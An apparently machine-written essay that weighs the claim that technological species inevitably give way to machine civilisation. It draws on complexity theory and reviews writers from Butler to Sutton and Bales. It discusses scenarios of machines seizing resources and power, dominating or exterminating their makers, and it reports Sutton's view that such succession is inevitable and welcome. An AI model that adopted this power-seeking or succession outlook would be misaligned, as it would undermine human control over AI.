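# Is machine civilisation the almost certain end of technological species? The case for it, and what computational complexity adds

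## The claim, and the ideas from complexity theory needed to judge it

A technological species is one that builds machines and improves them over generations. Humans are the only known case. Several writers argue that such a species will eventually build machines that outthink it, and that a machine civilisation will follow, meaning a society in which machines make the decisions and carry out production and further development. Some of them extend the argument beyond humans to any technological species, and regard the outcome as almost certain.

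The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) made nearly the same claim in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposing that most intelligence in the universe is already no longer biological. In Dick's timetable, a civilisation less than 100 years into its computer age is still biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years it may be a mixture of organism and machine, and after 1,000 years it has "almost certainly" become postbiological. The timetable rests on Dick's intelligence principle, which holds that a society able to raise its intelligence will do so, or put itself at risk by failing to. Since civilisations could have been arising for billions of years, and the biological phase lasts a few thousand at most, Dick estimated that one civilisation in a million is still in that phase. Dick also quotes a much earlier expression of the worry, Samuel Butler's 1863 warning that the machines "are gaining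 ground upon us".

Part of the dispute involves computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Sceptics use it to argue that no machine could gain the powers the claim depends on. Others use it to argue that nobody could check or contain a powerful machine. Both arguments rely on a few ideas that are simple to state but easy to misapply.

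### The chain of claims

Written out in full, the claim has five links:

1. A technological species builds machines as able as itself.
2. The machines become far abler, up to superintelligence: a machine, or group of machines, that does better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
3. The machines take the leading role.
4. The makers lose control of their own future, or die out.
5. This happens to almost every technological species.

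The words "almost every" make this a claim about a population of technological species, of which astronomers know only one member. Any of the other links in the argument can fail while the rest hold, and writers who agree about one outcome often disagree about the next, so the outcomes need separate names.

Succession means that machines take over the leading role from a biological species, whether or not the species survives. As Dick summarises it, the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a peaceful version in 1999, in which people choose to have their brains scanned and go on living as software, and biological intelligence falls behind.

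Under domination, the makers survive but no longer decide their own future. In a 1966 book on extraterrestrial intelligence that Dick also quotes, MacGowan and Ordway held that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to their complete control. They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping its machines distinctly less intelligent than their makers and regularly destroying them or clearing their memories.

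Extinction means that the makers die out. The fictional model is Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, in which war machines roam the galaxy destroying life wherever they find it, long after the species that built them has gone. Dick describes the Berserkers as only near-sentient, so extinction by machine does not require a superintelligence.

A writer may accept succession but reject domination and extinction. Dick argues from able machines to a universe full of them and says almost nothing about what happens to their makers. Dick treats how postbiological beings would use their powers as a question of values. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and expected people to take pride in such descendants. The physicist Frank Tipler stopped at an earlier step in the argument. In 1994 Tipler predicted machines as intelligent as a human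 within about thirty years, but expected them to improve human life and did not necessarily foresee a takeover.

One can also object to succession without fearing extinction. In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* described a debate about what people should do if they built an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably acts as its makers intend. Even then, thezvi and many others opposed handing the future over to it.

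### Problem size and running time

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit n cities, each exactly once, and return home by the shortest possible route. The number n is the size of the problem. Complexity theory is concerned with how the work needed to solve the problem grows as n grows.

The obvious method is to list every tour and keep the shortest. The starting city doesn't matter, and if distances are the same in both directions, neither does the direction of travel. So n cities allow (n − 1)!/2 different tours, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 tours. Twenty give about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that examined a billion tours a second would need almost two years to check them all. For twenty-five cities it would need nearly ten million years.

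A much better method dates from 1962. As *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems* (2026) explains, Richard Bellman, and separately Michael Held and Richard Karp, observed that whichever cities come first in the best tour, the tour must pass through them in the best possible order, since otherwise rearranging them would shorten the whole tour. An algorithm therefore doesn't need to store every partial tour, only the shortest path for each set of cities already visited and each city where the salesman might now be. There are 2ⁿ sets of cities, and the total work grows as n² × 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, twenty-five cities take about twenty seconds.

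Fifty cities, however, take about 89 years. Each added city roughly doubles the work. Growth is exponential when the work is multiplied by a fixed factor each time the size goes up by one. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Adding up the length of a given tour takes polynomial time, with only n additions for n cities. Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a rough boundary for what is practical. They call a problem intractable if it can be solved in principle, but only with time or memory that grows too fast with its size.

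The memory the 1962 method needs also grows about as 2ⁿ, and the method has proved very hard to improve on. *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP* (2026) still describes it as the fastest exact algorithm for the worst case. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (2026) describes a refinement that divides the running time by a slowly growing factor but leaves the base of the exponential at 2.

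### What a machine 1,000 times faster gains

Suppose an old machine can process inputs up to size n in a day, and a new machine performs 1,000 times as many steps in the same time. How much larger an input can the new machine process in a day?

If the number of steps grows as n², the new size m satisfies m² = 1,000 × n², so m is √1,000, or about 32, times n. If it grows as n³, m is 10 times n, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. If it grows as 2ⁿ, then 2ᵐ = 1,000 × 2ⁿ, so m = n + log₂ 1,000. The logarithm is just under 10, so the new machine handles about 10 more items.

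| Cost grows as | Gain from 1,000 times the speed | An old limit of 100 items becomes | With 1,000,000 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | about 32 times larger | about 3,160 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | about 10 more items | about 110 | about 120 |

The gain is slightly smaller still for the 1962 algorithm because of its extra factor of n². In the 89 years the old machine takes to solve the problem for 50 cities, the new one can solve it for 59.

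That last row of the table is the starting point for the objection from intractability, the argument that hard problems would leave even a vastly faster machine with only a small advantage over its makers.

A better algorithm does not necessarily let a faster machine solve much larger problems. The directed Hamiltonian cycle problem is a close relative of the travelling salesman problem, but without distances. The task is only to determine whether some round trip along one-way streets visits every place exactly once. The 2ⁿ barrier for this problem stood from 1962 until *Breaking the $2^n$ barrier for directed hamiltonicity* (Koana and Kumabe, 2026) reduced the growth to 1.9133ⁿ, a result theorists had wanted for decades. With the new algorithm, a machine 1,000 times faster can handle 10.6 more places in the same time, up from 10 more with the old one.

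### P, NP and NP-hard problems

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes, so they restate the salesman's task as the question of whether there is a tour no longer than a given limit. P is the class of such problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For the salesman's question, the evidence is a tour within the limit, which anyone can check by confirming that it visits every city and adding up the distances. Every problem in P is also in NP.

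A single tour cannot confirm a no-answer, because a shorter one might exist. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had established that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left at most 69 units to save, less than a hundredth of one percent. It took them until May 2004 to prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

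A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a fast general method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Theorists prove this with reductions, which translate one problem into another. For example, one problem asks whether a round trip along the roads between n towns can visit every town exactly once. We can translate it into a travelling salesman problem by setting the distance between two towns at 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does, then asking whether there is a tour of length n. A tour has n legs, so it can be that short only if every leg follows a road. A fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would therefore solve the road problem too.

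The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard. Lance Fortnow, in a primer in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), counts tens of thousands of such problems that reduce to one another, including finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Either all of these problems have fast algorithms or none does. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Most specialists expect that P and NP differ, and Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%. The belief that the travelling salesman problem has no fast general method is therefore a conjecture, though many attempts to find one have failed.

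Even if P and NP differ, NP-hard problems might not take exponential time. Until recently, many theorists assumed that they do, at least for a central problem called 3-SAT. The problem can be described using a panel of n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the panel obeys the rule if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The task is to tell whether some setting obeys every rule. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, the time this takes must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. The exponent in their running time grows as n × log log n/√(log n), which is slightly slower than n, though the running time is still far above any polynomial.

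Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the lower bounds based on the refuted hypothesis still hold, in very slightly weaker form, under an older hypothesis from 1990. The older hypothesis rules out any algorithm that lowers the exponent from n to a smaller fixed power of n, even n^0.99.

One entry in their table of surviving bounds changes the arithmetic above. If the salesman's cities are points on a flat map and distances are straight lines, the hypothesis rules out only running times clearly below 2 to the power √n. If the cost grew at exactly that rate, a machine 1,000 times faster could handle about 400 cities in the time it used to take for 100. The gain from a faster machine therefore depends on how quickly the cost of the particular problem grows, and it is not ten items for every NP-hard problem.

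### Worst cases, approximations and constant factors

These results all concern the worst case, which is the computation needed on the hardest inputs of a given size. The average case is the computation needed on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, for example cities scattered at random over a square, and it can be very different. Solvers have found provably shortest tours for instances of up to 85,900 cities, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against the objection from intractability. That many cities have 2 to the power 85,900 possible subsets, a number with nearly 26,000 digits, so the solvers cannot have worked through them all. They exploited structure that the hardest inputs lack. One solved instance does not establish the average case or guarantee that another map of the same size can be solved.

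Typical inputs are not always easy either. Cryptographers depend on problems that are hard for almost every key, because hardness only in the worst case would not protect messages. Codebreaking may now be the main exception to typical inputs being easy. Fortnow remarked in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, November 2026) that it was becoming difficult to name any other practical task for which people still needed P to equal NP.

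The other common way to deal with a hard problem is to accept an approximate solution. Most salesmen would be content with a tour that is nearly the shortest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, found by 2007, was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. At most, it was less than half a kilometre too long for every thousand kilometres.

A good result on one map is weaker than a guarantee for all maps, and guarantees depend on the kind of distances involved. Where a detour through a third city never shortens a trip, as on any ordinary map, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a tour at most 3/2 times the length of the shortest, and *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (2026) cites one that does slightly better. With arbitrary distances, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest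 unless P equals NP. This is because, if the distance between unconnected towns in the road network were raised from 2 to some enormous number, even a very loose approximation would reveal whether a tour along the roads exists.

*An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) gives an exponential method that gets within any chosen margin of error when distances are the same in both directions. Its running time grows as about 1.66ⁿ, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle about 14 more cities in the same time. Accepting a small error therefore helps enormously on some problems and hardly at all on others.

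Complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes 1,000 × n² steps is polynomial and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is exponential, but the exponential one finishes first for up to 18 cities. The new 3-SAT algorithms are an extreme case of this. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants through OpenAI's sharpest proof. They found that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, the running time it guarantees is shorter than that of trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. By comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has fewer than 300 binary digits. The theorem changes what theorists know about how running time grows, but it won't speed up any puzzle that anyone will ever pose.

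Solvers whose running times grow at the same rate can also differ in speed by a constant factor. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that careful code and specialised chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude without changing the growth rate. If two rivals both have running times that grow as 2ⁿ, one may still be a million times faster than the other.

### Intractable and undecidable problems

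Any list of cities has a finite number of tours, so a program that examines them all will eventually find the right answer, though it could take an impractically long time. Intractable problems are like this. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), if P and NP differ, many problems that are solvable in principle will stay out of reach in practice.

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. For example, someone might want to know whether a route planner that searches until it finds an acceptable tour will ever stop.

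If a checker always answered the question correctly, a programmer could build a second program around it. This program takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. It runs forever if the checker's answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When the second program is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

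A machine 1,000 times faster could handle about ten more cities in the travelling salesman problem, but no increase in speed would bring a general solution to the halting problem any closer. Undecidability, like NP-hardness, concerns all inputs at once. Turing's result rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but some programs are still easy to judge. Anyone who reads a program that adds up the length of one tour, prints the total and ends can see that it will certainly stop.

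## Why machine succession is said to be inevitable

The argument that a technological species will eventually lose the leading role to its machines is older than the electronic computer. It draws on evolution, history and rivalry between states, rather than on complexity theory, which deals with what machines could do once they exist. The futurist John Smart made a very strong version of the claim in Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), calling postbiological life "an inevitable development" on every Earthlike planet. He offered this as a personal conviction, but Steven Dick, Alexander Bolonkin and Richard Sutton have each tried to derive a similar conclusion from premises.

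### Butler, Turing and Moravec

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. It appeared less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as plants and animals are shaped by natural selection. People keep the designs that serve them best and abandon the rest, so watches might one day replace clocks entirely. Because people also keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, Butler expected humans to become "the inferior race".

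Butler thought that life under the machines could be comfortable, like that of a well-kept horse or dog. The machines would need people to feed, repair and build them, at least until they could reproduce without help, and some machines already made other machines. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler writes that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. But a society may be able to give up its machines even if it is unwilling to accept the losses. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which develops the same idea, the inhabitants do give them up.

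Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. Neither advantage depends on a theory of evolution. Turing concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," but he gave no separate argument that greater ability would lead to control.

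Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put the idea in terms of cultural evolution. Dick explains it by analogy with early life, when RNA or DNA may have replaced a more primitive system such as clay. Robots would likewise replace human bodies and brains as the carriers of culture. Moravec expected machines as complex as people within a century, a deadline that has not yet passed. The analogy supports succession only for someone who already thinks of people mainly as carriers of culture, and the takeover from clay is a conjecture.

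### Dick's argument from cosmic time

Dick's 2003 paper is the source of the timetable from biological to postbiological civilisations. It has three premises: some civilisations could be billions of years old, a technological civilisation can last a long time, and culture evolves so much faster than biology that old civilisations would have moved far beyond biological minds.

To estimate how old civilisations could be, Dick starts from a universe 13.7 billion years old in which the first Sun-like stars formed within about a billion years. If intelligence then took another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, it could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy. Combining this with other astronomers' estimates, Dick puts the maximum age of a civilisation at 1.7 to 8 billion years. The low figure is one astronomer's estimate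 of the median age, but the mistake matters little because the argument requires only a few thousand years. In *Permanence*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković also cites a later estimate that Earthlike planets in the galaxy are on average 6.4 billion years old, about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. All of these are estimates of the time available, and they don't establish whether any civilisation evolved.

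The evidence on lifetimes is much thinner. Humans are the only known example, and they have had radio for little more than a century. Dick doubts that even a nuclear war would end civilisation everywhere, but cites estimates that an impact large enough to bring it down may occur about every 300,000 years. A civilisation that could not overcome natural catastrophes might last tens of millions of years at most, while one that spread into space might last billions. Dick concedes that none of this is as certain as a rigorous deduction.

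The third premise must specify the direction of change as well as its speed, because fast change could lead anywhere. Dick gets the direction from the intelligence principle, which holds that cultures evolve mainly because societies try to preserve, extend and pass on their knowledge and intelligence. Dick writes that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved", and argues that knowledge benefits individuals, groups and whole societies, just as larger brains once helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids. Genetic engineering could also raise intelligence, but the structure of the human brain limits how far, so Dick expects machines to be the main route. This assumes that machines can match human intelligence, which Dick thinks will seem more reasonable over time.

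Dick acknowledges that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, and that even a good one could not predict the future of human culture, let alone any other, which leaves only extrapolation from present trends. Dick also allows that Moravec and Kurzweil may have underestimated the "moral and ethical brakes" on technology, given how bitterly Americans dispute abortion, a far smaller matter than replacing the species. Dick answers that such objections may weaken over time as the intelligence principle takes effect, but the dispute is over whether the principle would overcome moral resistance.

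Dick's "almost certainly" therefore applies only to civilisations that survive more than 1,000 years into their computer age, and only if the principle holds. Dick concludes in the paper that a postbiological universe is a real possibility, perhaps a probability. Message to Eagle's *Alien Life Inside A Postbiological Universe Where Time Has No Meaning* quotes him putting the chances at "greater than 50/50". The argument does not require violence, and Dick is willing to count artificial descendants as part of an enlarged humanity.

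The estimate that only one civilisation in a million is still biological comes from dividing a biological phase of 1,000 years by a machine phase of a billion. Suppose that species arise at a steady rate, that each spends 1,000 years in the biological phase, and that a fraction q of them then enter the machine phase while the rest die out. At any one time, the biological share of living civilisations is

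1,000 / (1,000 + q × 10⁹).

If q is 1, the biological share is one in a million, as Dick says. If q is 0.01, it is still about one in 10,000. Because machine civilisations last so long, they could be nearly all the civilisations in existence even if 99 species in 100 never produced one. If those 99 species stayed biological and also lasted a billion years, about 99% of civilisations would be biological. Even if Dick is right about which civilisations exist today, it does not follow that a typical species ends in succession.

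### Bolonkin's law of increasing complexity

Bolonkin (1999) predicted in *The twenty-first century*, a paper in the journal *Kybernetes*, that electronic minds would destroy humanity and all other biological life on Earth, and that nobody could prevent it. Bolonkin was a computer scientist and mathematician then working at NASA.

The argument begins with a proposed law of nature, under which systems that copy themselves multiply until they fill the space open to them, then become the base for more complex systems. These grow by using or destroying the simpler ones, and complexity keeps rising as long as outside conditions stay constant. On Earth, organic molecules led to microbes, then plants, animals, predators and finally humans, and Bolonkin regards electronic minds as the next level.

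Bolonkin's second premise is that no state can stay out of the race. A country that bans or strictly controls the research will fall behind its rivals, which will destroy or enslave it, as Europeans with ships and guns did to the peoples of the Americas. Ageing dictators would also have a personal motive, because a machine holding a copy of their minds would offer them immortality. The last premise is that a higher mind never serves a lower one. Bolonkin gives the example of humans, who experiment on apes and do not work for them.

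The supposed law fits the history of life poorly. Microbes, plants and animals still flourish at every level of Bolonkin's ladder. Many lineages have also become simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had. Bolonkin gives no measure of complexity that would settle such cases, and since the law allows lower levels either to survive or to disappear, it cannot be used to predict which would happen to humans. Outside conditions have not stayed constant either. Ćirković, drawing on the palaeontologist David Raup, notes that luck mattered more than genes in mass extinctions.

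The claim about higher minds generalises from one case, the relation between humans and other animals. Apes did not design humans or influence what humans would want, whereas the makers of a machine have at least a chance to shape its aims. Bolonkin considers the option of building only machines that put humanity first, but rejects it because no state could enforce that limit on its rivals. So the claim about higher minds also depends on the premise about competition.

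Unusually for this literature, Bolonkin gave dates.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers with the capabilities of the human brain | 2000 | Supercomputers had the required speed by 1996, but no machine in 2000 had the abilities |
| A new generation of computers that work with light | "Just ahead" in the late 1990s | Ordinary computers still use electronic chips |
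| A chip equivalent to a human brain, with a robot body, for $1,000 to $5,000 | 2020–2030 | Graphics cards with the required speed sold for about $200 in 2008, but they did not think like a person |
| Electronic immortality within reach of most people in industrial countries | 2020–2030 | Nobody has copied a human mind |
| The danger that destroys humanity | About 2017–2029 | Humanity survives |

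Bolonkin equated a human brain with a computer speed of one teraflop, or a trillion arithmetic operations a second. Computers reached that speed well before they gained the abilities expected to come with it. By 2022 the fastest supercomputer exceeded a million teraflops, equivalent to a million human brains on his measure.

Overconfident forecasts are common in the field. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, traces them partly to vague theoretical assumptions and partly to the temptation to profit from the turmoil around AI. A missed date shows that computing speed was a poor guide to the timing. It does not refute the claim that machines will take over eventually, and two of the periods Bolonkin forecast have not yet ended.

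### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton has defended machine succession since 2023, and in 2025 set out the argument for the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
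2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to humans augmented by it. Patel accepts all four steps and disagrees mainly about how to feel about the result. Sutton sees it as one of the great transitions of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and suggests that people could take pride in machines as their offspring. Patel replies that seeing machines as offspring is not very reassuring, since anyone would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

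Sutton's first step is true of the world today. But stopping one technology requires agreement only about that technology, not a consensus on how to run the world. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* also urges people to avoid centralised control based on fear and to seek decentralised cooperation, so the first step is partly a policy that Sutton recommends and that people could reject.

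The second step is stronger than the argument needs. Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding it, and engineers can train capable systems without knowing in detail how they work. Sutton believes that large language models, which learn largely by imitating human text, are the wrong starting point. If he is right, succession would take longer, but his objection would not rule it out.

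Marvin Minsky made the case for the third step decades earlier. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), Arthur C. Clarke quoted him as saying it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the world champion. There may be a ceiling above human level, or progress may slow as the problems get harder, but it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at our ability.

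The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The evidence for it looks strong when we compare species, since humans now decide the fate of every other ape, but it is much weaker when we compare humans with each other. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but governments controlled it, and the cleverest people in a country rarely govern. Even humans' advantage over other species may owe less to individual intelligence than Sutton's wording suggests. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare an Arctic seal. People learn it by imitating their elders, who learned it from earlier generations.

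Machines may be better than people at pooling knowledge, as Turing expected, so Henrich's point does not guarantee human control. But it suggests that power also depends on cooperation, ownership and law. Greater intelligence would help machines gain all three, or persuade people to hand them over, but Sutton gives no reason why this must happen.

### Whether one species' history is a law

Dick and Bolonkin both extend a trend on Earth to other worlds. Denning and Marino, in *Thinking about Intelligence in the Universe*, observe that much scientific speculation about intelligence elsewhere comes from ancient ideas about the order of the cosmos, or from assuming that the universe is uniform enough to extrapolate from Earth. How closely evolution on other planets would resemble evolution here is an open question. Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) took it up after astronomers had found that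 Earthlike planets are common and mostly much older than ours.

The best evidence for a law would be many independent cases. Eyes evolved many times in separate lineages, so a biologist has some basis for expecting them on another planet with light, but a species that builds computers has evolved only once. Human history offers a partial substitute, since people in the Americas and Eurasia independently developed farming, cities and writing. That suggests a tendency among humans, but the people in all those societies had the same kind of brain and much the same needs.

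Darwinian language can make the trend seem more general than it is. An essay in Scientific American presents AI systems as the ultimate winners of "Darwin's survival of the fittest". Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a given environment, which is sometimes the simpler or less intelligent form. *The future of intelligence in the Universe* (Friederich and Wenmackers, 2023) calls for humility about how intelligence develops in the long run. It criticises a different prediction, that fast-expanding civilisations will soon dominate the universe, but the prediction of machine succession depends on the same kind of extrapolation.

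### Whether competition rules out restraint

The argument from competition may be the most persuasive part of the case, because it does not require anyone to want succession. Suppose two rival states would both prefer that nobody built superintelligent machines, but each fears above all that the other will build them alone. If a builder can expect to stay in control, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and end up worse off than if neither had, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

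Bolonkin's other premises change the states' incentives. If nobody can control a higher mind, the winner of the race gains nothing lasting, and Bolonkin concedes that a victorious dictator might end up enslaved. A state that trusted its rival to hold back would then do best to hold back too. The race would continue only if the states distrusted each other or their leaders thought they could control what they built. Competition leads to disaster most reliably in the second case, where leaders do not believe Bolonkin's warning.

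The longer states are able to build the machines, the more likely it is that at least one will. Suppose ten states could build them, and each has a 95% chance of abstaining through any given decade, independently of the others. The chance that all ten abstain for one decade is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For ten decades in a row it is about 0.6%. However, states do not decide independently, because they watch one another, sign treaties and rely on the same suppliers. An agreement that has lasted for decades may also become easier to keep.

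History contains many cases of restraint, with mixed lessons:

- Japanese armies used firearms on a large scale in the late 1500s. The Tokugawa shoguns then restricted gunmaking, and for some two centuries they faced little pressure to reverse course. American warships forced the country open in the 1850s, much as Bolonkin's argument would predict.
- Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and influenza researchers paused work on more transmissible forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2012. In each case the pause was temporary, and research resumed under new rules.
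- The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them.
- Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a human being. Many countries forbid it, and a state that allowed it would gain little over its rivals.
- South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Many other states could build such weapons and do not, even though the weapons confer great power.

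Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Bolonkin's claim that abstaining states become weak and enslaved, because some of the world's richest countries have none. But several of these countries are protected by a nuclear-armed ally, and inspectors can look for the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb requires. Some states also did build the bomb, and machine succession might need only one builder. The historical record refutes the general claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, but it contains no example of all capable states permanently forgoing one that promised a decisive advantage.

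Bolonkin also writes that if a scientist tried to raise the intelligence of dogs or cats, the government would forbid it, because humanity would not want the trouble of clever animals demanding equal rights. This implies that governments can recognise a potential rival and refuse to create it. Bolonkin would presumably reply that clever dogs offer far less advantage than clever machines.

All these examples concern a planet with many rival states. Another technological species might have a single government, or social instincts that make cooperation easy. The argument from competition would then depend on other rivals, perhaps companies or factions.

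### From "can be improved" to "will be improved"

In Dick's account, the danger to a society that declines to raise its intelligence comes from competitors. If it has no competitors, or if they have all declined too, nothing enforces the intelligence principle.

Dick also says that the human brain has not changed in capacity for 100,000 years, which is an awkward precedent for Dick's argument. Larger brains had helped earlier hominids, but a brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and past a certain size the added intelligence may not have justified the extra energy. Machines could face a similar trade-off, at a much higher level, if each further gain in intelligence solved only slightly larger problems. The objection from intractability could bear on Dick's argument in this way.

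A more radical objection comes from Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002), which Ćirković examined in the essay of the same name. The novel treats intelligence as a trait like any other, which lasts only while it helps a species survive. Once a species has fully mastered a skill, it no longer needs to think about it, just as people throw a stone without calculating its path. Over millions of years, descendants that need no tools replace the toolmakers. One character compares these descendants with crocodiles. Humans might use machinery to occupy a swamp, but the crocodiles would take it back after any serious breakdown in society, since they need only swim and eat.

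Ćirković takes the hypothesis seriously but does not endorse it. An advanced civilisation could foresee the danger and build multiple safeguards, each ready to take over when the last one failed. Ćirković's later survey, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), again finds "many difficulties" with the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also hard to use against Dick because Schroeder's decline takes very many generations, while Dick's transition to machines takes about 1,000 years, so succession could come first. The hypothesis does show that someone can start from natural selection, as Dick does, and conclude that intelligence fades from the universe.

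A species might also choose a different course. According to Afflictor, the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf has suggested that humans could turn away from "machine fantasies" to a quieter and more efficient organic life. Stephen Webb's *Exploring an extention of Dick's 'intelligence principle'* (2023), by contrast, revisits Dick's principle in the light of recent technology and argues for extending it slightly. But an extended principle needs at least as much support as the original, and would raise the same question of why a society that can increase its intelligence must do so.

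In *Post-postbiological evolution?*, Ćirković (2018) directly criticises accounts of postbiological evolution, most of which treat the machine stage as final. He argues that in many scenarios the trend would later reverse, and postbiological beings would merge again with the living universe until nobody could tell the products of their culture from the natural environment. This would not prevent machine succession, but it does undermine Dick's inference from great age, because a civilisation a billion years old might have left the machine stage long ago.

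### Whether augmented makers count as successors

Sutton concludes that either machines or augmented humans will be in charge. Allowing for both outcomes makes his conclusion easier to defend, but the four steps then do not establish succession by machines alone. If people used implants to remain the most intelligent beings on the planet, his prediction would come true without machines taking the leading role.

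Whether such people count as successors depends on what the machinery does. Someone who checks a calculation with a computer is still making the decisions. If an implant formed the plans and the biological brain merely approved them, a machine would have taken the leading role, even from inside a human skull. There may be no clear boundary between these cases. Dick's timetable allows up to 900 years for mixtures of human and machine, and a society could pass through that stage without ever deciding to hand over control.

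Copied minds are harder to classify. Bolonkin holds that a personality is only the information in a brain, so a person would survive as an "E-man" if a machine copied their brain. If that is right, the forecast that most people in industrial countries could afford such a copy is hard to reconcile with the prediction that humanity will be destroyed, because many of those people would have become part of the electronic civilisation. If the copy is only a new being with the old person's memories, they would have died and left replacements. Sutton thinks that whether to regard such successors as part of humanity is a matter of choice. That may be true of the label, but someone deciding whether to be copied would also want to know whether they would survive.

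## From succession to domination or extinction

Sutton's four steps end with machines holding most of the world's resources and power, but leave open what happens to the people who built them. A powerful machine could ignore its makers, look after them, give them orders or use up what they live on. Writers on the subject have mostly tried to show that machines could seize vast power, and have spent much less time on why the makers would then lose theirs. The philosopher Adam Bales works through that second step in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*.

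### Power to act and power over others

Bales distinguishes power to act, which is the ability to do many things, from power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to act from the money the cure brings in, and the patients gain some too. Power over others requires someone to be subject to it. The usual reasons for expecting machines to seek power concern things like money, energy and factories, which give power to act, so it doesn't follow from these reasons that people would lose anything.

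Two further arguments could link succession to domination or extinction. Machines might take control of people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Or machines might gain and use their power in ways that happen to deprive people of land, energy or a say in events.

These losses can occur separately. Bales imagines machines that build a civilisation across the Milky Way and leave people in charge of most of the Earth's resources. People could live well and govern themselves, but they would influence almost nothing that happened in the galaxy. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and leaves open whether it amounts to disempowerment. It is a borderline case of domination, since people would still decide their own future on Earth, at least while the machines left them alone.

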